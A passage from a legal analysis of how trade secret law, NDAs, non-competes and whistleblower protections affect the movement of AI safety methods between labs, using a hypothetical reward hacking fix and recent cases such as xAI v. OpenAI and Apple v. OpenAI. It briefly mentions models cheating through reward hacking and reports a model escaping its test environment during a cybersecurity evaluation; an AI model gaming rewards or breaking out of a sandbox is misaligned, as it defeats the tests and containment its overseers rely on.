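California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a senior sales executive, left the lock maker Schlage for a main competitor. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. According to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*, he attended important Schlage meetings after accepting the new job and before telling anyone. He was therefore hardly more candid than Redmond. The court found no evidence that he had misused anything and would not infer it from his new job. In its view, the doctrine created an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete", a restriction the employee had never agreed to.

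Defenders of the doctrine reply that a secret is hard to recover once a competitor has it. FindLaw's *The Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* argues that competitors could otherwise benefit from costly research without taking any of the risk. That fairly describes Lab A's worry, but the doctrine puts the burden of preventing the loss on the researcher, who may have done nothing wrong.

Federal law is closer to California's position. Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids orders that stop a person from taking a job or impose conditions that conflict with a state's law against restraints on lawful work. A judge therefore can't use a federal claim to get around California's ban on non-competes. These limits don't apply to state-law claims, which an employer can bring in the same lawsuit. If the researcher had worked in an Illinois office, Lab A could still ask for an order like the one against Redmond.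 WilmerHale notes that many other states follow the doctrine, although Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises employers, says it has been used less often than people expected after *PepsiCo*. Lab A's argument would be weaker if she joined the university, because Redmond had gone to a direct competitor.

### Three hard cases at Lab B

Suppose a colleague at Lab B proposes a penalty scheme that the researcher saw fail at Lab A. She discloses negative know-how if she says that Lab A tried it and gives the result, but she is using her skill if she says that heavy penalties often make models timid and could have said so from published work and general experience. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret* places such secrets uncomfortably between the employer's property and the employee's experience. Ferzacca (2020) argues in *Transforming the Pile of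 Junk* that protecting them at all undercuts the general skill rule. According to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025), courts reject broad or vague claims to negative secrets, so Lab A would have to identify the particular variants of the scheme.

Now suppose she never mentions Lab A's settings and finds them again by running new experiments. This may not be independent discovery, because the *Restatement* counts relying on a secret to "assist or accelerate research or development" as use. If she tests three penalty sizes close to the one she remembers and stops when she reaches it, she has relied mostly on her memory. She has a much better defence if she chooses a wide range from published papers, writes it down before starting and runs the whole search. Even then, Lab A could argue that her confidence that a good setting existed persuaded Lab B to pay for the search. That argument is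 weak if published work already suggests that such a setting is likely to exist.

In the third case, she reviews a colleague's plan and says nothing, but looks doubtful. Pritt, a litigator, discusses a nearly identical hypothetical, in which an engineer shakes his head at an approach he knows won't work, and reports that some trial courts would not hold the engineer liable. That seems right, because a doubtful look could mean that the plan failed at Lab A, that it is expensive, or something unrelated to the plan. A colleague who knows where she used to work might still guess correctly, and over a year such looks could save Lab B many experiments.

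The difficulty of proving such use can also hurt her. The judge in *PepsiCo* was troubled that Redmond's word would be the only practical check on whether he was using the secrets. For this reason, a court that accepts inevitable disclosure may restrict her new job before she misuses anything. In California, Lab A generally has to wait for evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

### What clean rooms can do

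In a clean-room procedure, people who have never seen a protected product build their own version of it. In the classic use, in software, one team studied a competitor's program and described what it did, and a second team wrote new code from the description alone. Phoenix Technologies did this in the 1980s to make a substitute for the start-up software of IBM's personal computer.

The procedure works well against a copyright claim, because copyright protects the code but not the function the first team describes. It works less well against a trade secret claim, because the description may be the secret. If the researcher writes a specification saying which examples to add and when, Lab B's second team has received Lab A's method even though it never saw Lab A's files.

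A clean room therefore has to keep a new hire away from the work. Lab B could assign its reward hacking project to people who have no contact with her about it, so that its dated records show she took no part in the search. It could also give the search to AI agents that have never received anything from her and save their complete instructions and results, which would be better evidence than a colleague's recollection. Procopio's *California's Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation* recommends ordinary onboarding measures such as blocked USB drives and written reminders, which help keep out the test set but not what she remembers.

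The procedure also deprives Lab B of much of what it hired her for. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) advises people in her position to brush up on the public state of the art, work from general knowledge and be ready to start over. This is prudent legally, but for a safety method it can mean that Lab B spends months repeating failed experiments while its model goes on cheating. Lab B could instead let her work on a different safety problem, where her general skill is useful and she knows fewer of Lab A's secrets. She would still talk to the reward hacking team over lunch, and no procedure can later establish everything they learned from her.

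## When the hiring lab is liable

Lab B has its own reasons to take such precautions, because Lab A can sue it as well as the researcher, and Lab B has far more money to pay damages than the researcher does. Once Lab A has proved that the method is a trade secret, it must show that Lab B acquired, disclosed or used it, and that Lab B knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came to it by improper means or through a breach of duty.

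### What Lab B did and what it knew

Under the federal statute, improper means include theft, bribery and inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy. If a recruiter at Lab B asks the researcher to bring the test set and she does, Lab B has acquired it improperly, even if nobody there runs a model on it.

A claim based on use can also cover what the researcher remembers. If Lab B trains a model on Lab A's data mix and has reason to know about her duty of secrecy, Lab B has misappropriated it. Lab B could hardly deny knowing that she had promised confidentiality, since it probably requires the same promise from its own staff. It could more plausibly say it thought a particular number came from her own judgement. Former employers often write to the new employer to weaken this defence. A letter saying that she worked on an unpublished fix for reward hacking would make it much harder for Lab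 B to claim later that it didn't know.

Lab B can be liable even if its managers knew nothing about the misuse. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, and American courts have often applied this rule to trade secrets. A researcher who types Lab A's settings into Lab B's training code is doing her job, so Lab B could be liable. If she copied files during her last week at Lab A, she wasn't yet working for Lab B, so Lab A would need evidence that Lab B encouraged the copying or used the files afterwards.

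The EU Directive has a similar knowledge test, but it also forbids selling goods whose design or production significantly benefits from a misappropriated secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the misappropriation. A court could apply this to a model trained with Lab A's method, although it would have to decide whether a model that customers reach over the internet counts as goods. In the UK, individuals can avoid liability if they didn't know a secret was being misused. In *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013), the Supreme Court cleared a co-founder of a mosquito net company because she hadn't known that a colleague was using their former employer's secrets.

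### xAI v. OpenAI

The most direct guidance for AI labs comes from xAI's September 2025 suit against OpenAI. xAI claimed that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave.

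Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She held that an engineer's mere possession of source code was not enough, and wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that xAI pointed instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. She refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate because it should have investigated before suing.

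The amended complaint narrowed the case to a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior engineer at xAI, gave to OpenAI staff while OpenAI was recruiting Li. xAI alleged that Li had disclosed the reinforcement learning and post-training techniques behind Grok 4. (In post-training, developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from vast amounts of data.) OpenAI supposedly wanted the techniques because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). OpenAI maintained that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

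Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026, in part because xAI had not adequately alleged what OpenAI knew. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a page of posts from a Boston law firm, sets out the inferences xAI needed. Li had to have shown or read aloud a slide marked "confidential". OpenAI's engineers had to have taken the word to mean that the contents were confidential to xAI, although it could have referred to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private. They also had to have recognised the contents as a trade secret, not just as sensitive material. Each step had an equally plausible innocent explanation, and xAI alleged nothing to rule it out.

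Lin's other reason would protect a hiring lab even if the candidate did reveal secrets. She held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct, and xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received what Li presented. Her reasoning follows *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 California decision in which the court said that nobody "acquires" something inadvertently. She added that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", which she described as routine. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again.

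The ruling gives hiring labs limited protection. Lin judged only whether the complaint was adequate, without weighing evidence, and she didn't rule out that post-training techniques can be trade secrets. She also excused only passive receipt of a secret. Engineers who hear a secret in an interview and then knowingly put it into a training run have used it.

In the running example, Lab B can ask the researcher what she worked on. If the interviewer asks for the exact penalty size, or calls the next day to get the list of failed variants, Lab A has a much stronger argument that Lab B induced a breach.

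xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13. On the same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. Losing isn't enough to justify such an order. OpenAI must show that the claim was objectively baseless and that xAI brought it in bad faith. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI's evidence includes a letter it sent before the suit asking xAI for any factual basis. OpenAI also argues that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining it, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported.

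xAI is suing Li separately, and that case was still active in June 2026. Li denies wrongdoing. In 2025 the court issued a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. That finding is provisional. But for now the lab that heard the presentation has won, while the engineer who gave it is still a defendant. Lab A's former researcher would run a similar risk if she volunteered too much in an interview. Lab B might escape liability because it only listened, but she would still have disclosed a secret that she had a duty to keep.

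### Waymo, Apple and the evidence of copying

Companies have had more legal trouble when the people they hired took files from a former employer. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in 2016 to found a start-up. Uber bought the start-up within months. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, and Uber denied using Waymo's secrets.

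Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo about 0.34 percent of its equity, worth roughly $245 million at the time, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether Uber had used the files. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, then a presidential pardon.

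Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, also relies heavily on files and messages. It concerns consumer hardware, which OpenAI is developing through its subsidiary io Products, and names two former Apple employees as defendants. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, kept an Apple laptop after leaving for OpenAI and exploited a login bug to download dozens of confidential files. It also alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked Apple staff to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews for "show and tell" sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the evidence so far is "the tip of the iceberg".

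Beck Reed Riden compares Apple's complaint with xAI's. xAI could allege only that OpenAI had listened, while Apple alleges that OpenAI requested specific confidential objects. xAI also had to infer what OpenAI's engineers understood from the word "confidential". Apple cites an internal document on its security checks for departing employees, which Tan and colleagues allegedly sent to recruits before the recruits resigned. The document mentions the employees' confidentiality obligations, so Apple says OpenAI can't claim ignorance of them.

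OpenAI denies the allegations. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), it says Liu was helping a former colleague find information for Apple's own work, Tan followed normal recruiting practices, and Apple hasn't properly identified a trade secret. OpenAI can also cite *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), which Apple won. In that case, a California appeals court held that hiring people who keep a competitor's knowledge in their heads isn't misappropriation without some independent wrongful act.

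Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor who has defended strong trade secret protection, drew a similar distinction. He told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be "a problem for OpenAI" (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

Apple did well in the early hearings. On October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect complete forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details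 about its recruitment practices and employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). None of this establishes that OpenAI took anything, and Davila was also considering OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. OpenAI says that an employee who returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple says it has found no evidence of this.

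### What these cases mean for safety methods

Files and messages matter so much partly because outsiders can't easily tell how a lab trained its model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI would eventually have had to show that a particular file or technique had shaped OpenAI's model, a question Lin never reached. One of Apple's claims is somewhat easier to prove, because Apple alleges that OpenAI had a supplier perform Apple's metal-finishing technique, and the supplier could testify. Lab A, like xAI, would have difficulty showing that its methods had shaped Lab B's next model. A message such as "use the Lab A numbers" would be far more persuasive evidence than any change in the model's behavior.

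xAI's final complaint is the clearest example of a suit between AI developers over know-how disclosed in conversation. iyO, a start-up in a trademark dispute with OpenAI over the name "io", added trade secret claims in March 2026, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026). But that dispute concerns OpenAI's hardware venture, so it offers little guidance on training methods.

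No publicly reported suit appears to concern a method that someone took to another lab for the sake of safety. Labs may tolerate such transfers, few may take place, or some disputes may end with a private letter before reaching court. A lab that did sue would have no reason to mention safety. A fix for reward hacking is a reinforcement learning and post-training technique, the same broad category as the secrets xAI claimed, and Lab A's lawyers could describe it that way.

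### How a lab that wins may still become cautious

OpenAI defeated xAI's suit before trial but says it still spent more than a million dollars. Its fee request leaves out several people's time and all of its investigation before the suit, and the partners' rates ran as high as $1,573 an hour, according to Beck Reed Riden. OpenAI can easily afford this, but for a small non-profit that hired Lab A's researcher, a similar bill could use up the budget for several other researchers, even if it won the whole case. A state university might have some protection, because states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court, but Lab A could still sue the researcher.

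A lawsuit also takes up staff time and exposes private records. In Apple's case, OpenAI has to copy employees' devices and explain how it recruits people. Davila resisted Apple's broadest request, which was to inspect every device and repository containing Apple's secrets, and called it a "huge ask". If Lab A sued over reward hacking, it would probably ask for Lab B's training logs and internal messages. A judge could restrict who at Lab A saw them, but Lab B would still have to show its most sensitive project to a competitor's lawyers and experts.

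Companies are also more likely to face such a suit than they used to be. Beck Reed Riden cites a count of 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024 and the most since companies gained the right to bring civil trade secret claims under federal law in 2016. The count covers every industry, so it doesn't measure the risk to an AI lab in particular.

Hiring companies respond with screening and instructions. Procopio also suggests watching for unusual file transfers during a new employee's first months, training managers not to ask for former employers' information, and creating a procedure for reporting secrets that arrive by accident. Most of this does very little harm to safety. Lab B doesn't need Lab A's files on its servers, and a reporting procedure might stop a stray document from contaminating a project.

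The instructions to managers could do more harm if Lab B applies them crudely. A manager who has learned to avoid discussing Lab A may never ask the researcher what she thinks of Lab A's published paper, although both are free to discuss it. The researcher may also keep quiet about general lessons that belong to her own skill and knowledge, since she has nothing to gain personally from testing what she is allowed to share. Lab B could go further and ask candidates not to present unpublished work. Such caution can make legal sense even for a lab that would probably win in court.

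Legal caution may affect some safety methods more than others. Lab B has a commercial reason to accept some legal risk for a reward hacking fix. It has much less reason to do so for the bioweapons classifier, so a lawyer who advises against using a new hire's knowledge of the classifier will meet less resistance. A well-advised Lab B would consider that Lab A is also less likely to sue over the classifier, but a general rule against discussing former employers' work would cover both methods equally.

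The risk of litigation hasn't stopped AI companies from hiring their competitors' staff. Apple says in its complaint that more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Hiring figures can't show whether new employees have become more guarded about what they tell their colleagues. Court records can't show this either, because withholding advice doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

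## Confidentiality agreements and the disclosures the law protects

Lab A's former researcher almost certainly signed an NDA when she joined, and it may forbid her to share things that trade secret law would allow her to.

### What an NDA adds

A typical employment NDA covers all the non-public information a worker learns on the job. It usually excludes anything she knew before she arrived or later gets lawfully from someone else. Lab A doesn't have to prove that the information has economic value because it is secret to enforce the NDA. Lab A might struggle to show that secrecy makes the bioweapons classifier valuable, but it could still sue the worker for breaking her promise if she described the classifier's rules to a rival. The general idea behind the reward hacking fix is probably not a trade secret, but the NDA could cover any part of it that nobody has published.

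Contract remedies are weaker than those in trade secret law. A court can order her to keep her promise and can award Lab A damages for the loss her breach caused, but contract law doesn't generally allow punitive damages. In the US, each side also pays its own lawyers unless the contract provides otherwise. Lab A can bring contract and trade secret claims together, since the uniform act leaves contract remedies intact.

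Many NDAs have no end date, but courts in some states, including Illinois, have refused to enforce such agreements for information that isn't a trade secret. California also limits how much an NDA can cover. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a securities trader's agreement treated almost anything usable in the trading business as confidential. The Court of Appeal held that these terms would in effect keep him out of his profession, so they were void under the state's ban on non-competes. Lab A would therefore be safer with an NDA covering unpublished data mixes and settings than with one covering all information relating to AI safety. If a court struck down the broader NDA, Lab A would have only trade secret law to rely on.

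Departing staff may also sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements based on public facts. The researcher would breach this clause, but not her NDA, if she wrote a blog post using only public figures to argue that Lab A spends too little on safety. If she instead praised Lab A's method and gave its settings, she would breach only the NDA.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

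Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, which they had already earned and which made up much of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity at stake at nearly $2 million.

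The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

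This reversal did very little to spread safety methods, because former employees still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential. They could now say publicly that they thought the company was careless, but they couldn't publish a training technique they had learned there. Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit agreement, was still under a duty of confidentiality.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping NDAs kept them from speaking up about the risks they saw. They wanted staff to be able to raise concerns with boards, regulators and the public, but accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when doing so. They did not ask for a right to share methods.

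Other labs had used similar terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The company added a similar commitment to its safety policy that October, the same month OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. Neither company released its former staff from confidentiality about how it trains its models.

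### Terms that affect universities

NDAs between organisations sometimes include a residuals clause, which lets people use what they remember of the other side's confidential information. The usual wording covers only unaided memory, often excludes anything a person memorised on purpose, and grants no rights under patents or copyright. Within those limits, the clause overrides the rule that relying on memory is no defence.

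Suppose Lab A showed a university group its reward hacking work under an agreement with a residuals clause. The group could later use the general idea and whatever it remembered about the failed variants, but it would have to return the test set. Some clauses allow use but not disclosure, so whether the group could publish what it remembered would depend on the wording. Employment NDAs seldom contain a residuals clause, so the researcher probably can't rely on one.

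University research contracts commonly give a company one to three months to review a manuscript before its academic partners submit it. During this pre-publication review, the company can look for its own confidential information and apply for patents. Universities generally refuse to let a sponsor veto a paper, both to protect academic freedom and because American export controls exempt research that its authors are free to publish. A right to suppress the results can endanger that exemption, but a review limited to patents and the sponsor's own confidential information doesn't.

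A sponsor's power to veto publication can keep useful findings from the public for years. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to test a company's thyroid drug under a contract that forbade publication without the company's written consent. She found that cheaper versions were equivalent. The company attacked the study, and Dong withdrew the paper from a leading medical journal in 1995, when the university would not back her against a possible lawsuit. The journal published it in 1997. An AI lab that funded academic work on its own safety methods under a similar contract could also block publication of an unwelcome result.

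If the researcher moves to a university, her old NDA still binds her, and it contains none of these academic terms. The university could ask Lab A for a research agreement listing what her group may use and publish, but Lab A would be free to refuse.

### What American law lets her report

Several laws override secrecy for particular disclosures. For trade secrets, the main federal one is section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. It gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law in two situations:

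- She discloses the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".
- She includes it in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding, so that the public can't read it.

If she sues her employer for retaliating against her over such a report, she may also give the secret to her attorney and use it in the case, again under seal. Any confidentiality agreement that an employer has made or updated with an employee or contractor since May 2016 must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report violations. An employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal statute from an employee it failed to notify in either way.

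The immunity has some large gaps. It applies to liability under "trade secret law" and doesn't mention contracts, so Lab A could argue that its NDA still binds her. It doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, such as staff at the EU's AI Office. It also doesn't apply if Lab A is doing something dangerous but legal. Wallerstein and Stabile report in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* that a court has applied the immunity to a claim under state trade secret law, as its wording suggests.

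Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has used the rule against both privately held and listed companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The rule would protect an employee who reported that a lab had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported a hazard that the lab had described honestly.

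California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues think the threshold is too high.

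SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would often include someone on a safety team, but might not include an engineer who came across a hazard by chance. Because the definition refers to employees, former employees have a less certain claim to protection.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. Current and former employees and contractors could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees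 of Congress, or anyone at their employer who supervises them or can address the problem. An employer that retaliated could have to reinstate the whistleblower and pay twice the lost wages, plus damages. No contract could waive these rights.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for the bill with the case of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems. They argue that current law might not have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand, because the risk might not have been illegal.

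Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but would remove the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They note that the bill doesn't cover the staff of outside evaluation organisations, who often test a lab's unreleased models without working for the lab. They would also add protection, missing from the bill, for disclosure to the public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

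Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by autumn 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, announced the backing of 22 groups. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

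The Senate failed, in a 50–46 vote, to bring the defence bill to the floor, and negotiators may have to work from the Senate committee's text, according to the watchdog group POGO. Without a floor debate, the Senate had no chance to adopt the amendment, though negotiators could still add it. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the committee's text with the House version in mid-October. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

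The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or regulations related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The override could put parts of SB 53 in doubt. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, announced a broader bill, not specific to AI, for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

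### European law

European law is more generous, at least on paper. Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant was doing one of the following:

- exercising the right to freedom of expression and information
- revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest
- as a worker, telling workers' representatives something they needed for their legitimate functions
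- protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises

Only one of these exceptions, the one about workers' representatives, specifies who must receive the information, so the others can cover disclosure to a newspaper or the public. A separate EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act.

English courts recognise a public interest defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a company that made police breathalysers gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machine's accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication even though the company had done nothing wrong, because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. Section 1833(b) would not protect an American employee who did the same, because a newspaper is neither an official nor an attorney.

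### Reporting a danger and handing over the remedy

The American rules let a researcher report a danger or a violation to an authority, but not share the remedy with a rival lab or a university. One supporter of the federal bill, in a press release from Chris Coons's office (2025), called it a "safety valve" that would get legitimate national security concerns to regulators. A regulator can then order a lab to deal with the danger, but other labs don't learn how to do so from that process.

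The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, makes a similar division. The largest developers would have to undergo outside safety assessments, and the government could read the full reports. But the public versions could leave out trade secrets and "a frontier developer's risk-prevention mechanisms", which would include many safety methods even if they aren't trade secrets.

In the running example, the researcher's immunity depends on whom she tells and why. Suppose Lab A has promised, in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, to apply its reward hacking fix to every frontier model. The researcher knows that Lab A skipped the fix on one model to save time. She could report this to California's attorney general as a suspected violation, and section 1833(b) would let her describe as much of the method as the report required. If Lab A had kept its promise and she only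 wanted the government to know that every lab should use the fix, she would have no immunity, because she would not be reporting a violation.

Either way, her report would probably not bring the method to Lab B. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate federal statute, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The attorney general could make Lab A keep its promise without having the power to give Lab A's settings to anyone else.

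None of the American rules protects her if she gives those settings to Lab B herself, even if Lab B's model is plainly dangerous without them. She could tell Lab B that its grader has a loophole if she found it by examining Lab B's own system. If the federal bill passed, it would also protect her from retaliation by Lab B for warning her new managers that they were ignoring a serious danger. But the bill covers information about the danger, so she would have a hard time using it to defend against a claim by Lab A that she had disclosed the settings.

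Section 1833(b) doesn't cover posting a preprint, a paper put online before peer review, because that isn't a confidential report to an official. SB 53 and the federal bill don't include the public among their permitted recipients either. The researcher could argue that the First Amendment protects her right to publish. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), however, the California Supreme Court held that a judge may in some circumstances forbid someone to post trade secrets online. It reasoned partly that technical information about decrypting DVDs added nothing to public debate.

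A paper on whether labs can stop their models from cheating has a better claim to public importance. Still, a court could decide that the public needs to know about the cheating but not the exact size of the penalty. The researcher also promised Lab A secrecy, while Bunner had only reposted code that other people had put online.

Her chances would be better in Europe. She could argue under Article 5 that by publishing a safety method she was exercising her freedom of expression, or that publication serves a legitimate interest in public safety. Lab A would reply that she could have described the problem without publishing the method itself, and a court might well agree. Article 5 also limits only the remedies that the Directive provides, so Lab A might still have a claim for breach of contract.

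### Whether public policy could fill the gap

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company discovered that its client's well had strayed under neighbouring land and told the neighbours, despite having promised confidentiality. The federal appeals court in Denver refused to enforce the promise. This helps the researcher because the surveyors told a private party rather than an authority. But the neighbours were the victims of the possible wrong that the surveyors revealed, and Lab A has not wronged Lab B by keeping its own research secret.

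Courts have been less sympathetic to employees who take more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee had copied about 11 gigabytes of company data, partly to support a fraud claim on behalf of the government. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her on the contract claim. It left open whether a public policy exception existed, but said that anyone relying on one would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. The researcher would find it hard to justify copying the whole test set if a short description of the problem would be enough.

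The *Restatement*'s commentary on trade secrets is more promising because it says courts are likely to recognise a privilege to disclose some information relevant to public health or safety, depending on the purpose of the disclosure and how the person obtained the information. This could cover information about how to prevent or fix a hazard, as well as information about the hazard itself. Sprankling argues that employees should be able to disclose a trade secret, in narrow circumstances, when human health and safety require it.

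The case for protecting disclosure is again stronger for the bioweapons classifier than for the reward hacking fix. If Lab B had released a model that helps people make dangerous pathogens, and Lab A's classifier would block those requests at once, a judge might be reluctant to punish the researcher for explaining how the classifier works. But the judge would also want to know why she hadn't gone to the government or asked Lab A first.

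A researcher who breaks Lab A's NDA on public policy grounds takes a risk even if her argument is good, because she would find out whether it worked only after Lab A had sued her. A ruling that the NDA was unenforceable also wouldn't necessarily defeat a trade secret claim over the same disclosure. A careful lawyer would tell her to get Lab A's written permission before sharing anything, and Lab A has no duty to give it.

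## Non-competes and garden leave

An NDA limits what the researcher may say in her next job, while a non-compete can keep her from taking that job for months. Non-competes are attractive to Lab A because it doesn't have to work out which parts of her knowledge are secret. But they also keep her from using her general skill and knowledge at the new lab during that time.

Garden leave is a paid notice period in which a departing employee remains employed by the lab but does no work and may not start a job elsewhere. British contracts often include both garden leave and a non-compete, and many shorten the non-compete by the time spent on garden leave.

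A non-solicitation clause lets a researcher join another lab but forbids her to recruit former colleagues or approach the old employer's customers. This can matter when several people each know part of a method, because she couldn't invite the colleagues who ran the experiments to follow her. They could still apply to the new lab on their own.

Repayment and forfeiture terms may require an employee who joins a competitor to return a signing bonus or give up shares she has already earned. If the sum is large enough, these terms have much the same effect as a non-compete.

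### California's ban and its limits

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Courts must apply this to any employment non-compete, "no matter how narrowly tailored". The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so Lab A could bind the founder of a safety start-up that it bought, but not an ordinary researcher. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to include a non-compete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until February 2024 to tell affected staff, including many who had already left, that their non-competes were void.

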